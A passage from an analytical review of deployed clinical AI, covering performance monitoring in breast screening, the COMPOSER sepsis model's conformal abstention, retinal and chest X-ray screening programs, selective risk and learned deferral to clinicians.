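A weekly chart of the cancers themselves does no better. The average is 7.2 and the standard deviation is about 2.7, so three standard deviations below the average is less than zero. Even a week in which the program caught no cancer would not trigger an alert. The service would have to combine about 100 weeks of results before the expected shortfall, 80 cancers, equalled three standard deviations, and by then the program would have missed cancer in those 80 women.

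If people read the same images, the service can use a faster method and count how many of the cancers they found were also flagged by the program. Kelly and colleagues estimate that 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers are enough to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points, and they equate this with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, it would take about 19,000 to 25,000 examinations, or four to six months at 1,000 a week. Measuring sensitivity in a smaller group of women, such as an ethnic minority, could take years.

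This method leaves out cancers that the human readers also missed. British women attend screening every three years, so some of those cancers appear between screenings, as interval cancers, and others are found only at the next screening. Kelly and colleagues waited 39 months to count them all. The sensitivity of Google's program was 54.1% against the full count and 91.3% against screen-detected cancers alone. A hospital that compared an early figure with a baseline from full follow-up would think the program had improved greatly, so both figures need the same length of follow-up.

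### Fewer labels and disagreement between readers

Because confirmed outcomes are scarce, Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that get more information from each one. A hospital can ask experts to re-read a sample of images, but a random sample of 200 women would include only one or two with cancer. Concentrating on images where the program and the human reader disagree is more efficient, as long as the calculation corrects for how the images were chosen.

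Suppose the program and the human reader disagree about 80 of 1,000 women. Experts re-read all 80 cases, plus a random tenth of the other 920, and find 30 errors by the program in the first group and one in the second. Because only a tenth of the second group was re-read, that one error counts as ten, and the estimated error rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. Without this weighting, 31 errors in 172 re-readings would give a rate of 18%. The estimate is rough, since one more or one fewer error in the random sample would change it by a percentage point.

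Expert re-reading of screening images cannot find some cancers, however the images are sampled. Reviewers in Aberdeen had classified 86 of the interval cancers by the time of the study. In 68 of them, they could see no lesion on the earlier screening images even in hindsight, so those cancers could be detected only later.

How often two readers disagree is a useful signal of falling performance, and a service can measure it without confirmed outcomes. If the readers recall shares a and b of the same women, they disagree about at least |a − b| of them. In every month after the Aberdeen upgrade, Mia recalled at least 23.8% of the women and the first reader at most 7.9%, so they disagreed about at least 15.9%. The services in Kelly and colleagues' study sent between about 3% and 12% of women to a third reader, so a service using Mia in this way would have noticed the extra work.

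Where no person reads the same images, comparing several AI models with one another can help detect falling performance. A developer trains the models separately for the same task. They tend to agree on images like those in their training data, but their training does not force them to agree on unfamiliar ones. Rising disagreement therefore suggests that the program is receiving images unlike those it was trained on. This monitoring looks for a trend across many images, whereas abstention concerns a single image.

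Agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because models can share the same errors. If five models each missed 10% of cancers independently, all five would miss only one cancer in 100,000. But if half of each model's misses came from one faint kind of tumour that all of them overlook, they would miss 5% of cancers together without disagreeing. They would also still agree after an upgrade that raised all five scores equally. The comparison with human readers worked in Aberdeen because the upgrade affected Mia but not the readers.

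### Investigating, recalibrating and suspending

Kelly and colleagues tested a monitoring routine on current patients at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24. The software's results did not affect anyone's care. Because outcomes were not yet available, the team used the recall rate instead and decided in advance that the software's rate should exceed the first reader's by no more than two percentage points. They also set a limit on the number of cases that would need a third reader.

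After about two weeks, the program's recall rate was 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. The team raised both thresholds. In the following weeks, the program's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, exactly two points above the first reader's rate, but only to 10% at the second, more than five points above. The routine found the problem quickly, but one adjustment solved it at only one of the two services.

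The team attributes the high rates partly to the original thresholds being based on data from 2016. Since then, the services had acquired newer machines and the human readers had become less likely to recall patients. The change in recalls is a problem for the monitor, because a limit set relative to the human readers shifts whenever their behaviour changes. Adding a fixed baseline would show whether the software or the readers had changed.

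When a chart signals a change, it makes sense to start with the explanations that are easiest to check: missing images, an unusual mix of women, a new machine or software version, or an update to the AI. Staggered upgrade dates make the cause much easier to identify. Aberdeen upgraded its four machines at different times, and each machine's jump followed its own upgrade, so coincidence is very unlikely. A service that upgrades one machine first and compares it with the rest can find such a fault before it spreads to the others.

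If the program still ranks women well, moving the threshold may be enough, but choosing a new threshold takes more data than many hospitals can collect. According to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a developer used 10,000 cases from each of two centres to set their thresholds. Recall rates alone are also a risky guide, because if recalls rise when more women have cancer, raising the threshold to bring them down will miss some of those women. The London test included only 73 screen-detected cancers, too few to establish how the higher thresholds affected sensitivity. If the ranking has deteriorated, changing the threshold will not fix it, and the developer has to retrain the program.

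Until the cause is clear, the hospital can suspend the program and go back to having a second person read the images, if it has enough readers. In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, replacing the second reader with AI cut total reading time by 32%. Restoring the second reader would therefore increase reading time by 47%, and a service that had reduced its staff to match the saving could not provide the extra time at short notice.

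### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence in favour of screening AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The program's risk score determined whether a second radiologist also read it, and the program marked suspicious areas for them.

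Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval, an 18% increase, is just below that limit. A serious increase in missed cancers is therefore unlikely, though the 12% reduction may be due to chance. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI support also raised the number of cancers found at screening by 29% and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

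Other trials had broadly similar results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists without reducing detection, and a Korean study in which AI support raised detection by 13.8%.

Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, calls integrating the software into existing IT systems "a rather low bar to get started". Aberdeen's experience suggests the bar should be higher. MASAI enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, so its results don't establish how well the software works with machines, versions or thresholds that a hospital adopts later. Its specificity was measured for radiologists and software together. Radiologists could dismiss the program's false alarms, so the number of those alarms can't be worked out from that figure. The trial's recall rates are also a poor baseline for other places. In an interim analysis cited in *Augmentation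 or erosion?*, they were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, less than half of Aberdeen's normal rate.

England began a larger trial in November 2026. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, that is about 5,600 cancers, enough to measure sensitivity separately for many machines and patient groups. But because women are screened every three years, some cancers missed in the trial's last months will not be found until about 2032.

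## COMPOSER, a sepsis model that can decline to predict

Unlike the Epic model that Michigan used in 2020, COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, checks whether a patient resembles its training cases before it makes a prediction. If not, it labels the patient "indeterminate" and gives no score. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents this abstention mainly as a way to reduce false alarms, which can come from missing data, faulty entries or unfamiliar kinds of patient.

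### From the record to a prediction

Every hour COMPOSER takes 40 items from the patient's record. Thirty-four are vital signs and laboratory results, and the rest are facts such as age and length of stay. Staff don't measure all 34 every hour, so COMPOSER carries the latest value forward. If a patient has not yet had a test, COMPOSER uses an average value.

Yesterday's blood pressure is a poor guide to today's, so the model also reduces the weight of old readings. A value measured δ hours ago gets the weight

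f = 2 / (1 + e^(α²δ/24))

A fresh value has a weight of 1. With α = 1, the weight falls to 0.88 after six hours and 0.54 after a day. Training sets a separate α for each variable because some variables go out of date faster than others. The average is zero on the model's scale, so a low weight moves an old value towards the average.

The developers limited what the model could learn from the timing of tests. Doctors test patients more often when they are already worried about them, so a model that used the frequency of testing might learn to detect the doctors' suspicion. Testing habits also differ between hospitals.

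A small neural network then compresses the weighted values into a summary of 40 numbers. The conformal check compares this summary with stored summaries of earlier patients. If it finds a match, a second network converts the summary into a risk score between 0 and 1.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction ranks a new case against earlier ones by how unusual it looks. A nonconformity score measures this, with higher scores for more unusual cases. For a single measurement, the score could be the distance from the average. The developer computes the score for a calibration set of n earlier patients. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) keeps these patients separate from the ones used to build the scoring method, since a method can make its own training cases look more typical than they are.

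The p-value of a new patient is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

The added 1 counts the new patient. Suppose there are 99 calibration patients and one of them is as unusual as the new patient. Then p = (1 + 1)/100 = 0.02, and a check with a 5% limit rejects the case. If five calibration patients were as unusual, p would be 0.06 and the check would accept it.

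The method assumes exchangeability, which means the order of the patients carries no information. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. Only five of those ranks give a p-value of 0.05 or less, so the check has a 5% chance of rejecting her by mistake. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives the general rule that, for a familiar case, the chance that p is at or below a limit is at most that limit. This holds for any nonconformity score, even a bad one.

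The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that every new p-value depends on the same set. If the scores in that set are low, all new patients look more unusual than they should. With 99 calibration patients, the actual rate of mistaken rejections would usually be between 2% and 9%, and a larger set narrows that range.

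There is no matching guarantee that the check will detect unfamiliar patients. Detection depends on the score, which the developer has to choose with the expected kinds of outlier in mind, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. If the score uses only temperature and heart rate, the check will accept a patient with a rare liver disease when both readings are normal. The prediction for an accepted patient can still be wrong, because the model can also misjudge patients who look ordinary.

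Conformal prediction can also give a set of possible answers that should contain the right one in a chosen percentage of cases. This guarantee can fail badly when the data are not exchangeable. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, sets with a 90% target contained the right answer for only 22% to 25% of patients in data from a different source. Two of the models still gave a single answer for nearly every patient, so their output looked decisive.

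A model can also meet its target overall but fall short for a particular group, such as patients with no recorded urine output, as You, Ou and colleagues (2026) note in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*. Calibrating separately for patients with and without a chosen measurement reduced the worst group's error by a median of 1.9 percentage points. But when the team evaluated hospitals one at a time in one of its two datasets, the reduction was smaller for two of the three models, and the error increased for the third.

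### How COMPOSER applies the check

COMPOSER compares a numerical summary of each patient with two stored sets of summaries, one from septic cases and one from non-septic cases. Its nonconformity score is the sum of the negative cosine similarities between the patient's summary and the stored ones. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of magnitude, so doubling every number in a summary would not change its score. The model rejects a case only if its p-value is 0.05 or less for both sets.

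The formula in the 2021 paper leaves out the added 1, which makes little difference with a large set. The choice of cases matters far more. The developers searched the training data for the limits on missing values and prediction error that gave the best results, with extra emphasis on catching sepsis. They then built the sets only from cases within those limits, instead of drawing cases at random. New patients are not exchangeable with cases selected this way, so the 5% guarantee does not apply.

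A valid check would wrongly reject at most about 5% of familiar cases. In testing, COMPOSER rejected at least 24.6% of non-septic hours in every intensive care group, including one that the team had drawn at random from the same hospital's patients as the training data. "Indeterminate" therefore means roughly that a case is unlike the well-documented, correctly classified ones the developers selected. That may be a useful warning, but it does not show statistically that the patient is rare.

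### The 2021 development study

The study covered 515,720 patients in emergency departments and intensive care units at UC San Diego and Emory University Hospital. The team trained the model on San Diego patients and tested it on other San Diego patients and on Emory patients. AUC ranged from 0.925 to 0.953. These figures are not comparable with the Epic model's 0.63 at Michigan, because the team silenced COMPOSER for six hours after each alarm and counted alarms up to 48 hours before sepsis as correct.

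Across all groups, COMPOSER rejected about 20% of hourly records from patients without sepsis and 8% from patients with it. In the median test group, the model rejected every septic hour for only 1.1% of patients with sepsis.

To measure false alarms, the team compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network that used the same number of inputs and never abstained. The results at Emory were:

| Unit and model | AUC | Specificity | False alarms per patient-hour |
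|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, COMPOSER | 0.925 | 90.7% | 0.043 |
| Intensive care, plain network | 0.910 | 67.0% | 0.296 |
| Emergency, COMPOSER | 0.938 | 94.7% | 0.038 |
| Emergency, plain network | 0.910 | 82.1% | 0.172 |

In a 20-bed intensive care unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. Shashikumar and colleagues credit the reduction to rejecting unfamiliar cases, but the plain network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements. In intensive care, the plain network raised false alarms in 33% of non-septic hours and COMPOSER in about 9%, a difference of 24 percentage points. COMPOSER rejected at most 28% of those hours, so rejection could explain the whole difference only if the plain network had raised false alarms in most of the rejected hours. That is possible because the developers kept misclassified cases out of the stored sets, but the weighting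 probably helped too.

The positive predictive values in intensive care, 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the plain network, are harder to explain. The plain network raised nearly seven times as many false alarms, so it would have needed more than six times as many correct ones to reach 23.0%. COMPOSER had already flagged 79% of septic hours, which leaves too few for such an increase, so these figures can hardly all describe the same alarms. Running COMPOSER on the same patients with the check on and then off would show the check's effect much more clearly.

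### The nurse alerts in San Diego

UC San Diego switched on COMPOSER's alerts in two emergency departments on December 7, 2022. Brooks (2024), in *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, reports that the model had first run silently for nine months while the team looked for its mistakes. The alert appears when a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score is above the threshold. The nurse can respond that they suspect no infection, that treatment is under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. Doctors see only a small blue cross. The hospital chose to alert nurses because each has at most four patients, while a doctor may have more than a dozen.

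*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month on average. In over half of cases, nurses said they would notify a doctor, and they closed only 5.9% of alerts without an answer.

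The main question was how many patients would have died without the alerts. To estimate this, the team used a Bayesian structural time-series model, which in simplified form is

y_t = μ_t + βx_t + ε_t

Here y_t is the death rate in month t, μ_t is a trend that can change over time, x_t represents measured influences such as age, severity of illness, Covid-19 and season, and ε_t is random variation. The team fitted the model to the months before the launch and projected it forward. The estimated effect is the difference between the projected and actual death rates.

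| Outcome | Before | Projected without alerts (95% interval) | Observed with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8% to 13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Received the full treatment bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5% to 51.0%) | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% (81.3% to 84.4%) | 84.6% |

The treatment bundle requires blood tests, antibiotics and fluids within set times. The 1.9-percentage-point difference in mortality is a relative reduction of 17%, or about 22 fewer deaths in five months.

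More than half of that difference comes from the projection. Deaths fell by only 0.8 points from their earlier average, and the other 1.1 points are a projected rise that did not happen. A rise was plausible, because the alerts began in winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. But the projection was based on only two earlier winters, both during the pandemic. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and there was no comparison hospital without alerts. The result for the treatment bundle is more convincing, because its projection barely differs from the earlier average.

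The alerts may not account for all of that improvement either, because the launch came with teaching sessions and frequent feedback for nurses. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) describes a later randomized trial with 66 doctors in the same departments, in which prompt AI feedback on past cases raised bundle compliance from 70.1% to 82.9%. The trial didn't test COMPOSER, but it shows that feedback alone can produce such a gain. It found no significant difference in deaths.

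Even if the San Diego alerts saved lives, the study cannot show that abstention contributed. The score, the check, the nurse alert and the training all began at the same time, and no group of patients had the same alerts without the check. The study also followed only patients with sepsis, but abstention is mainly meant to prevent false alarms for patients without it. A hospital could isolate the effect of abstention by randomly assigning patients to a version of COMPOSER that withholds scores for unfamiliar cases or a version that shows them.

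### Later versions and wider use

UC San Diego Health's *Study: AI Surveillance Tool Successfully Helps to Predict Sepsis* (2024) reports that by January 2024 the hospital was also using COMPOSER in many inpatient units. The 2021 study had not included ordinary wards. Staff on those wards usually take fewer measurements, so the model may reject more cases there. The 2024 article also discloses that four of the researchers co-founded a company, Healcisio, to sell such tools.

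*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that adds a language model to read doctors' notes when COMPOSER's score is between 0.5 and 0.75. The language model looks for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it, and a separate calculation ranks these 19 conditions by probability. The system raises an alert if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. In a silent test on 754 emergency visits in 2024, positive predictive value rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%.

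The scoring rules favoured the new version. For a patient with sepsis, an alert counted as correct if sepsis was anywhere in the top five diagnoses, but for a patient without sepsis, it counted as false only if sepsis was ranked first. The test also didn't evaluate abstention. A patient who scores 0.6 is similar enough to the training data for the model to score her, but the prediction is uncertain. An indeterminate patient gets no score, so her notes are never passed to the language model.

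No randomized trial of COMPOSER has been published yet. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* is about a different product, made by Bayesian Health.

### What happens to an indeterminate patient

The San Diego alert appears only for scores above the threshold, so a nurse would apparently see no alert for either an indeterminate patient or a low-risk one. Ordinary care continues, and COMPOSER runs again an hour later, when new test results may have made the case familiar. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that it was "not readily obvious" how staff should treat the two kinds of patient differently.

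Staff may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. *Deciding with the machine* gives the example of an inexperienced nurse who delays reporting a patient's decline because the system has flagged nothing. This is an illustration, not a finding, but an experiment suggests the same risk. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat written cases of severe breathing difficulty, for which an AI estimated the probability of three possible causes. One group saw all the estimates. For the other group, the software replaced the wrong estimates and a few correct ones with the message "the model defers to you".

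| | No AI | Wrong estimates shown | Estimates withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong estimates eliminated the extra overtreatment but not the extra undertreatment, even though everyone in that group had confirmed beforehand that a withheld estimate did not count for or against a diagnosis. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support and by two among those who had, though the study was too small to establish that difference. The clinicians could still see estimates for the other causes, which may have drawn their attention away from the withheld one. COMPOSER makes only one prediction and shows no message when it abstains, so the effect on its users could be larger or smaller.

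*AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) proposes that a clinical AI should call in a person whenever it detects a problem with its own output. The design has four layers. The first estimates uncertainty, the second checks the context and the explanation for a prediction, the third looks for ethical problems, and the fourth passes the case to a person who has final authority. Roy presents the concept and its mathematics but leaves testing on clinical data to later work.

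Calling a person for every indeterminate result would be impractical with COMPOSER. If the model rejected a quarter of hourly records in a 20-bed intensive care unit, staff would get five calls an hour, about as many as the plain network's false alarms. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest sorting the rejected cases, for example by how much data is missing, so that the software could recommend a blood test where one would help. A hospital could also call a nurse only when a patient's results have been indeterminate for several hours.

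They also suggest using the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases to decide when to review or retrain the model. This share, like the recall rate in breast screening, can be calculated without waiting for diagnoses. San Diego's published monitoring plan instead tracks the median of each input and checks sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks. By the time of the 2024 study, neither accuracy figure had fallen far enough to require retraining.

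## Eye and chest screening systems that refer unclear images to people

IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, reports when it cannot use an image, so staff know to retake it or send the patient to a specialist. COMPOSER, by contrast, shows nurses no message when it withholds a patient's score. In 2018 IDx-DR became the first AI that the US Food and Drug Administration allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. It is now called LumineticsCore, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026).

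### From photograph to referral

Diabetic retinopathy can cause blindness, but early treatment prevents much of the vision loss. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the eye examinations that guidelines recommend. IDx-DR lets family doctors' offices test for the disease without staff who can interpret retinal images.

Suppose a woman with diabetes comes in for a check-up. An assistant takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Within seconds, a first algorithm checks that the photographs cover the right area and have good enough focus, exposure and colour balance. If the photographs fail, the algorithm indicates whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the assistant tries again. After three failed attempts, the assistant gives the patient drops that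 widen the pupils, and can then try three more times.

Once the photographs pass, a second algorithm looks for bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and combines its findings into one result. If the result is "more than mild" disease, the doctor refers the patient to an eye specialist. If not, she comes back in a year. If the photographs still fail after the drops, the system gives no result, and a specialist has to examine her.

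### The 2018 trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care practices. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, and expert readers in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the program's results. The program's maker paid for the trial, but an outside firm held the software and the data until the end.

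Of the 852 patients with a completed expert grading, 819 (96.1%) got a result from IDx-DR. Sensitivity was 87.2%, and specificity was 90.7% after correcting for the extra high-risk patients the team had recruited. The program detected 37 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight. Earlier studies found that ophthalmologists had a sensitivity of 33% to 73% against the same grading scale.

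Ten of the 33 patients without a result had more than mild disease. If all 33 saw a specialist, the program and the referrals together would find 183 of the 208 patients with that level of disease, or 88%. The other 25 had photographs that passed the quality check, but IDx-DR gave them a negative result.

### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's eye-screening program was supposed to give an answer in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the program at 11 clinics and interviewed them.

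The program rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

A patient whose image the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing wages and travelling without a car. Nurses resented sending people away when they could see no sign of disease in the photograph, and some nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected images. Slow internet connections delayed the images that were good enough. One nurse said that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients", some of whom had been waiting since six in the morning.

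Rejection was also common in the American trial, where more than a third of patients needed at least one retake. But the operators had a routine for retakes and eye drops, and only 4% of patients ended up without a result. The Thai clinics had much less spare capacity. Their specialists were used to reading photographs remotely, though, and it might have been kinder to send them the rejected images before referring the patients.

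### Later deployments

Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, ran the Google program at nine Thai clinics with a stronger safeguard, in which regional specialists also read every image. This is safe, but it saves the specialists no work. Among 7,651 patients, the program's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and specificity was about the same.

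Clinics in India that use Google's program to screen for diabetic retinopathy take up to three photographs of each eye, then use drops if none is usable. They refer any patient whose image the program cannot grade. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) audited the program after it had screened more than 600,000 people. In a sample of 4,537 images, every patient with severe disease had qualified for referral. But the program rejected 20.9% of the images, while expert graders found only 13.1% unreadable, so it must have rejected at least 350 that people could read. Google had set the quality threshold high to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis. A hospital could lower it, but the program would then make more mistakes on poor images.

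A German diabetes hospital used IDx-DR without pupil-dilating drops and did not allow retakes once staff had submitted the photographs. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, report that of 875 patients, 10.5% had no photograph and the program rejected the photographs of another 26.1%. Ophthalmologists could read some of the rejected images, but these made up only about 5% of all available images, so the quality check was only slightly stricter than they were. Most of the problems came from small pupils, cataracts and inexperience. One medical student's rejection rate fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

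The patients without a result were also sicker than average. Among patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% had no full set of photographs. Patients without a result were also older, with a mean age of over 60, compared with 46 for those who got one. So a clinic that treats "no result" as negative will miss the people it most needs to find. In a larger study at the same hospital, *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) found that IDx-DR's sensitivity was 90% among patients with a result, but 53% when they counted every diseased patient without one as missed.

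### Chest X-rays that bypass the radiologist

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports only chest X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reads all the rest, including those with obvious disease. It was the first program of its kind to receive European certification for reporting without a radiologist. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that British radiation rules still require a person to sign each report.

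Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), tested ChestLink on stored X-rays from 1,529 Danish hospital patients, 1,100 of them abnormal. It identified 1,090 of the abnormal X-rays and missed one of the 617 with critical findings. The original radiology reports had a sensitivity of 72.3%, according to HealthDay's *AI Has High Sensitivity for Abnormal Chest Radiographs*. ChestLink achieved its higher sensitivity by being extremely cautious. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, which would have reduced the number radiologists had to read by about 8%.

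AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a much larger British test, in which ChestLink cleared 9,821 of 82,761 X-rays (about 12%) as normal. Clinicians had reported something abnormal in 426 of the cleared X-rays (4.3%), but the researchers considered only 15 (0.15% of those cleared) clinically significant. An old lung scar, for example, may be worth reporting even if it doesn't change the patient's treatment. Because the error rate depends so heavily on what counts as normal, a hospital needs to define that before it can set a limit on errors.

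ChestLink did better in primary care, where more people are healthy. Oxipit's *ChestLink autonomous AI application clinical performance* describes a Finnish study of 9,579 X-rays in which the program cleared 36.4% of the normal ones with a sensitivity of 99.8%.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two quantities describe any system that decides some cases and passes on the others:

coverage = cases the system decides / all cases

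selective risk = wrong decisions / cases the system decides

IDx-DR's coverage in the 2018 trial was 96.1%. It made 25 missed diagnoses and 65 false alarms in 819 decisions, a selective risk of 11%. ChestLink decides only on the X-rays it clears, so its only possible error is clearing an abnormal one. In the Danish test, 10 of the 130 X-rays it cleared were abnormal, a selective risk of 7.7%, even though it caught 99.1% of abnormal X-rays.

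Changing the confidence threshold changes both quantities. In *Using AI to identify unremarkable chest radiographs for automatic reporting* (2024), Plesner's team tested another commercial program at three thresholds on 1,231 X-rays with notable findings and 730 without. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the share cleared at each threshold, and the rest of the table follows from those shares.

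| Sensitivity | Normal X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 | 12 | 18% | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 | 25 | 21% | 6.1% |

The last step lowers sensitivity by one percentage point and clears only 54 more X-rays, 13 of which are abnormal. The average error rate of 6.1% does not show that the program is wrong about nearly one in four of these additional cases. Hardly anyone would hand a radiologist's work to a program that is wrong that often, but a hospital that took this step would be doing so for those 54 X-rays.

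The same threshold gives different results where disease is rarer. If only 100 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal and the program's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the program clears 424 normal X-rays and one abnormal one at the middle setting. Coverage more than doubles, to about 42%, and selective risk falls to 0.2%.

When most people are healthy, a program can have a low selective risk and still miss much of the disease. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, including one from India in which a program sorted 99.8% of more than a million X-rays without a radiologist. By the reviewers' reconstruction of the counts, only 0.1% of the X-rays it cleared were abnormal, but it missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal X-rays, or a third. A program that called every X-ray normal would have had a selective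 risk of 0.3%.

The review's best result comes from a Moscow study run by Vasilev's own team, in which a program cleared 54.8% of 575,549 screening X-rays and missed 290 of the 260,348 abnormal ones, about 0.1%. The reviewers conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. That seems premature, because they rate five of the 11 studies as having a high risk of bias, and only two studies tested the software on patients as they arrived.

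Poschkamp and colleagues compared IDx-DR, which gives fixed categories, with RetCAD, which scores each eye from 0 to 5 and so lets a hospital adjust the threshold. In the table, all patients without a usable result are assumed to see a specialist, and "missed" means that the program cleared a patient with more than mild disease.

| Program and referral threshold | Cleared, of 1,716 patients | Missed | Missed as a share of those cleared |
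|---|---|---|---|
| RetCAD, maker's threshold | 1,347 | 80 | 5.9% |
| RetCAD, threshold balancing sensitivity and specificity | 1,152 | 35 | 3.0% |
| RetCAD, any score above 0.1 | 950 | 15 | 1.6% |
| IDx-DR | 816 | 18 | 2.2% |

Moving from the maker's threshold to the strictest one adds 397 referrals and finds 65 more patients, or about six extra referrals for each additional patient found. This is worthwhile if specialists have the time, because the disease causes blindness and responds to early treatment. However, the team chose the new thresholds using the same patients it tested them on, so they will probably perform somewhat worse elsewhere.

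### Learning when to defer

A threshold on the program's confidence does not account for how accurate the clinicians are. If clinicians also do badly on the cases that are hard for the program, referring those cases to them helps little. Learned deferral uses past cases to estimate whether the program or the clinician is more likely to be right.

CoDoC, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, does this without looking at the image. For each past case it needs the diagnostic program's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It then finds the ranges of scores in which the program has been more reliable than the clinicians. In outline, a new case with score s goes to a clinician if

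program's error rate near s > clinicians' error rate near s

Suppose that among 200 past cases with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, the program misjudged 40 and clinicians misjudged 24. New cases in that range would go to a clinician. Among 1,000 cases with scores below 0.1, the program misjudged 5 and clinicians misjudged 20, so the program would decide new cases in that range. A full version of this method also has to weigh missed disease against false alarms, which rarely matter equally.

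On stored British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two people and an arbiter, without missing more cancers, and it reduced clinicians' work by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15%, but only for three of the five commercial programs it was used with.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a later system that applies the idea to grading liver scarring. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early scarring. A decision model that divided the cases between them reduced the number needing a radiologist by 74% to 92%. This supports the principle but is not a new test of CoDoC, which is a different system.

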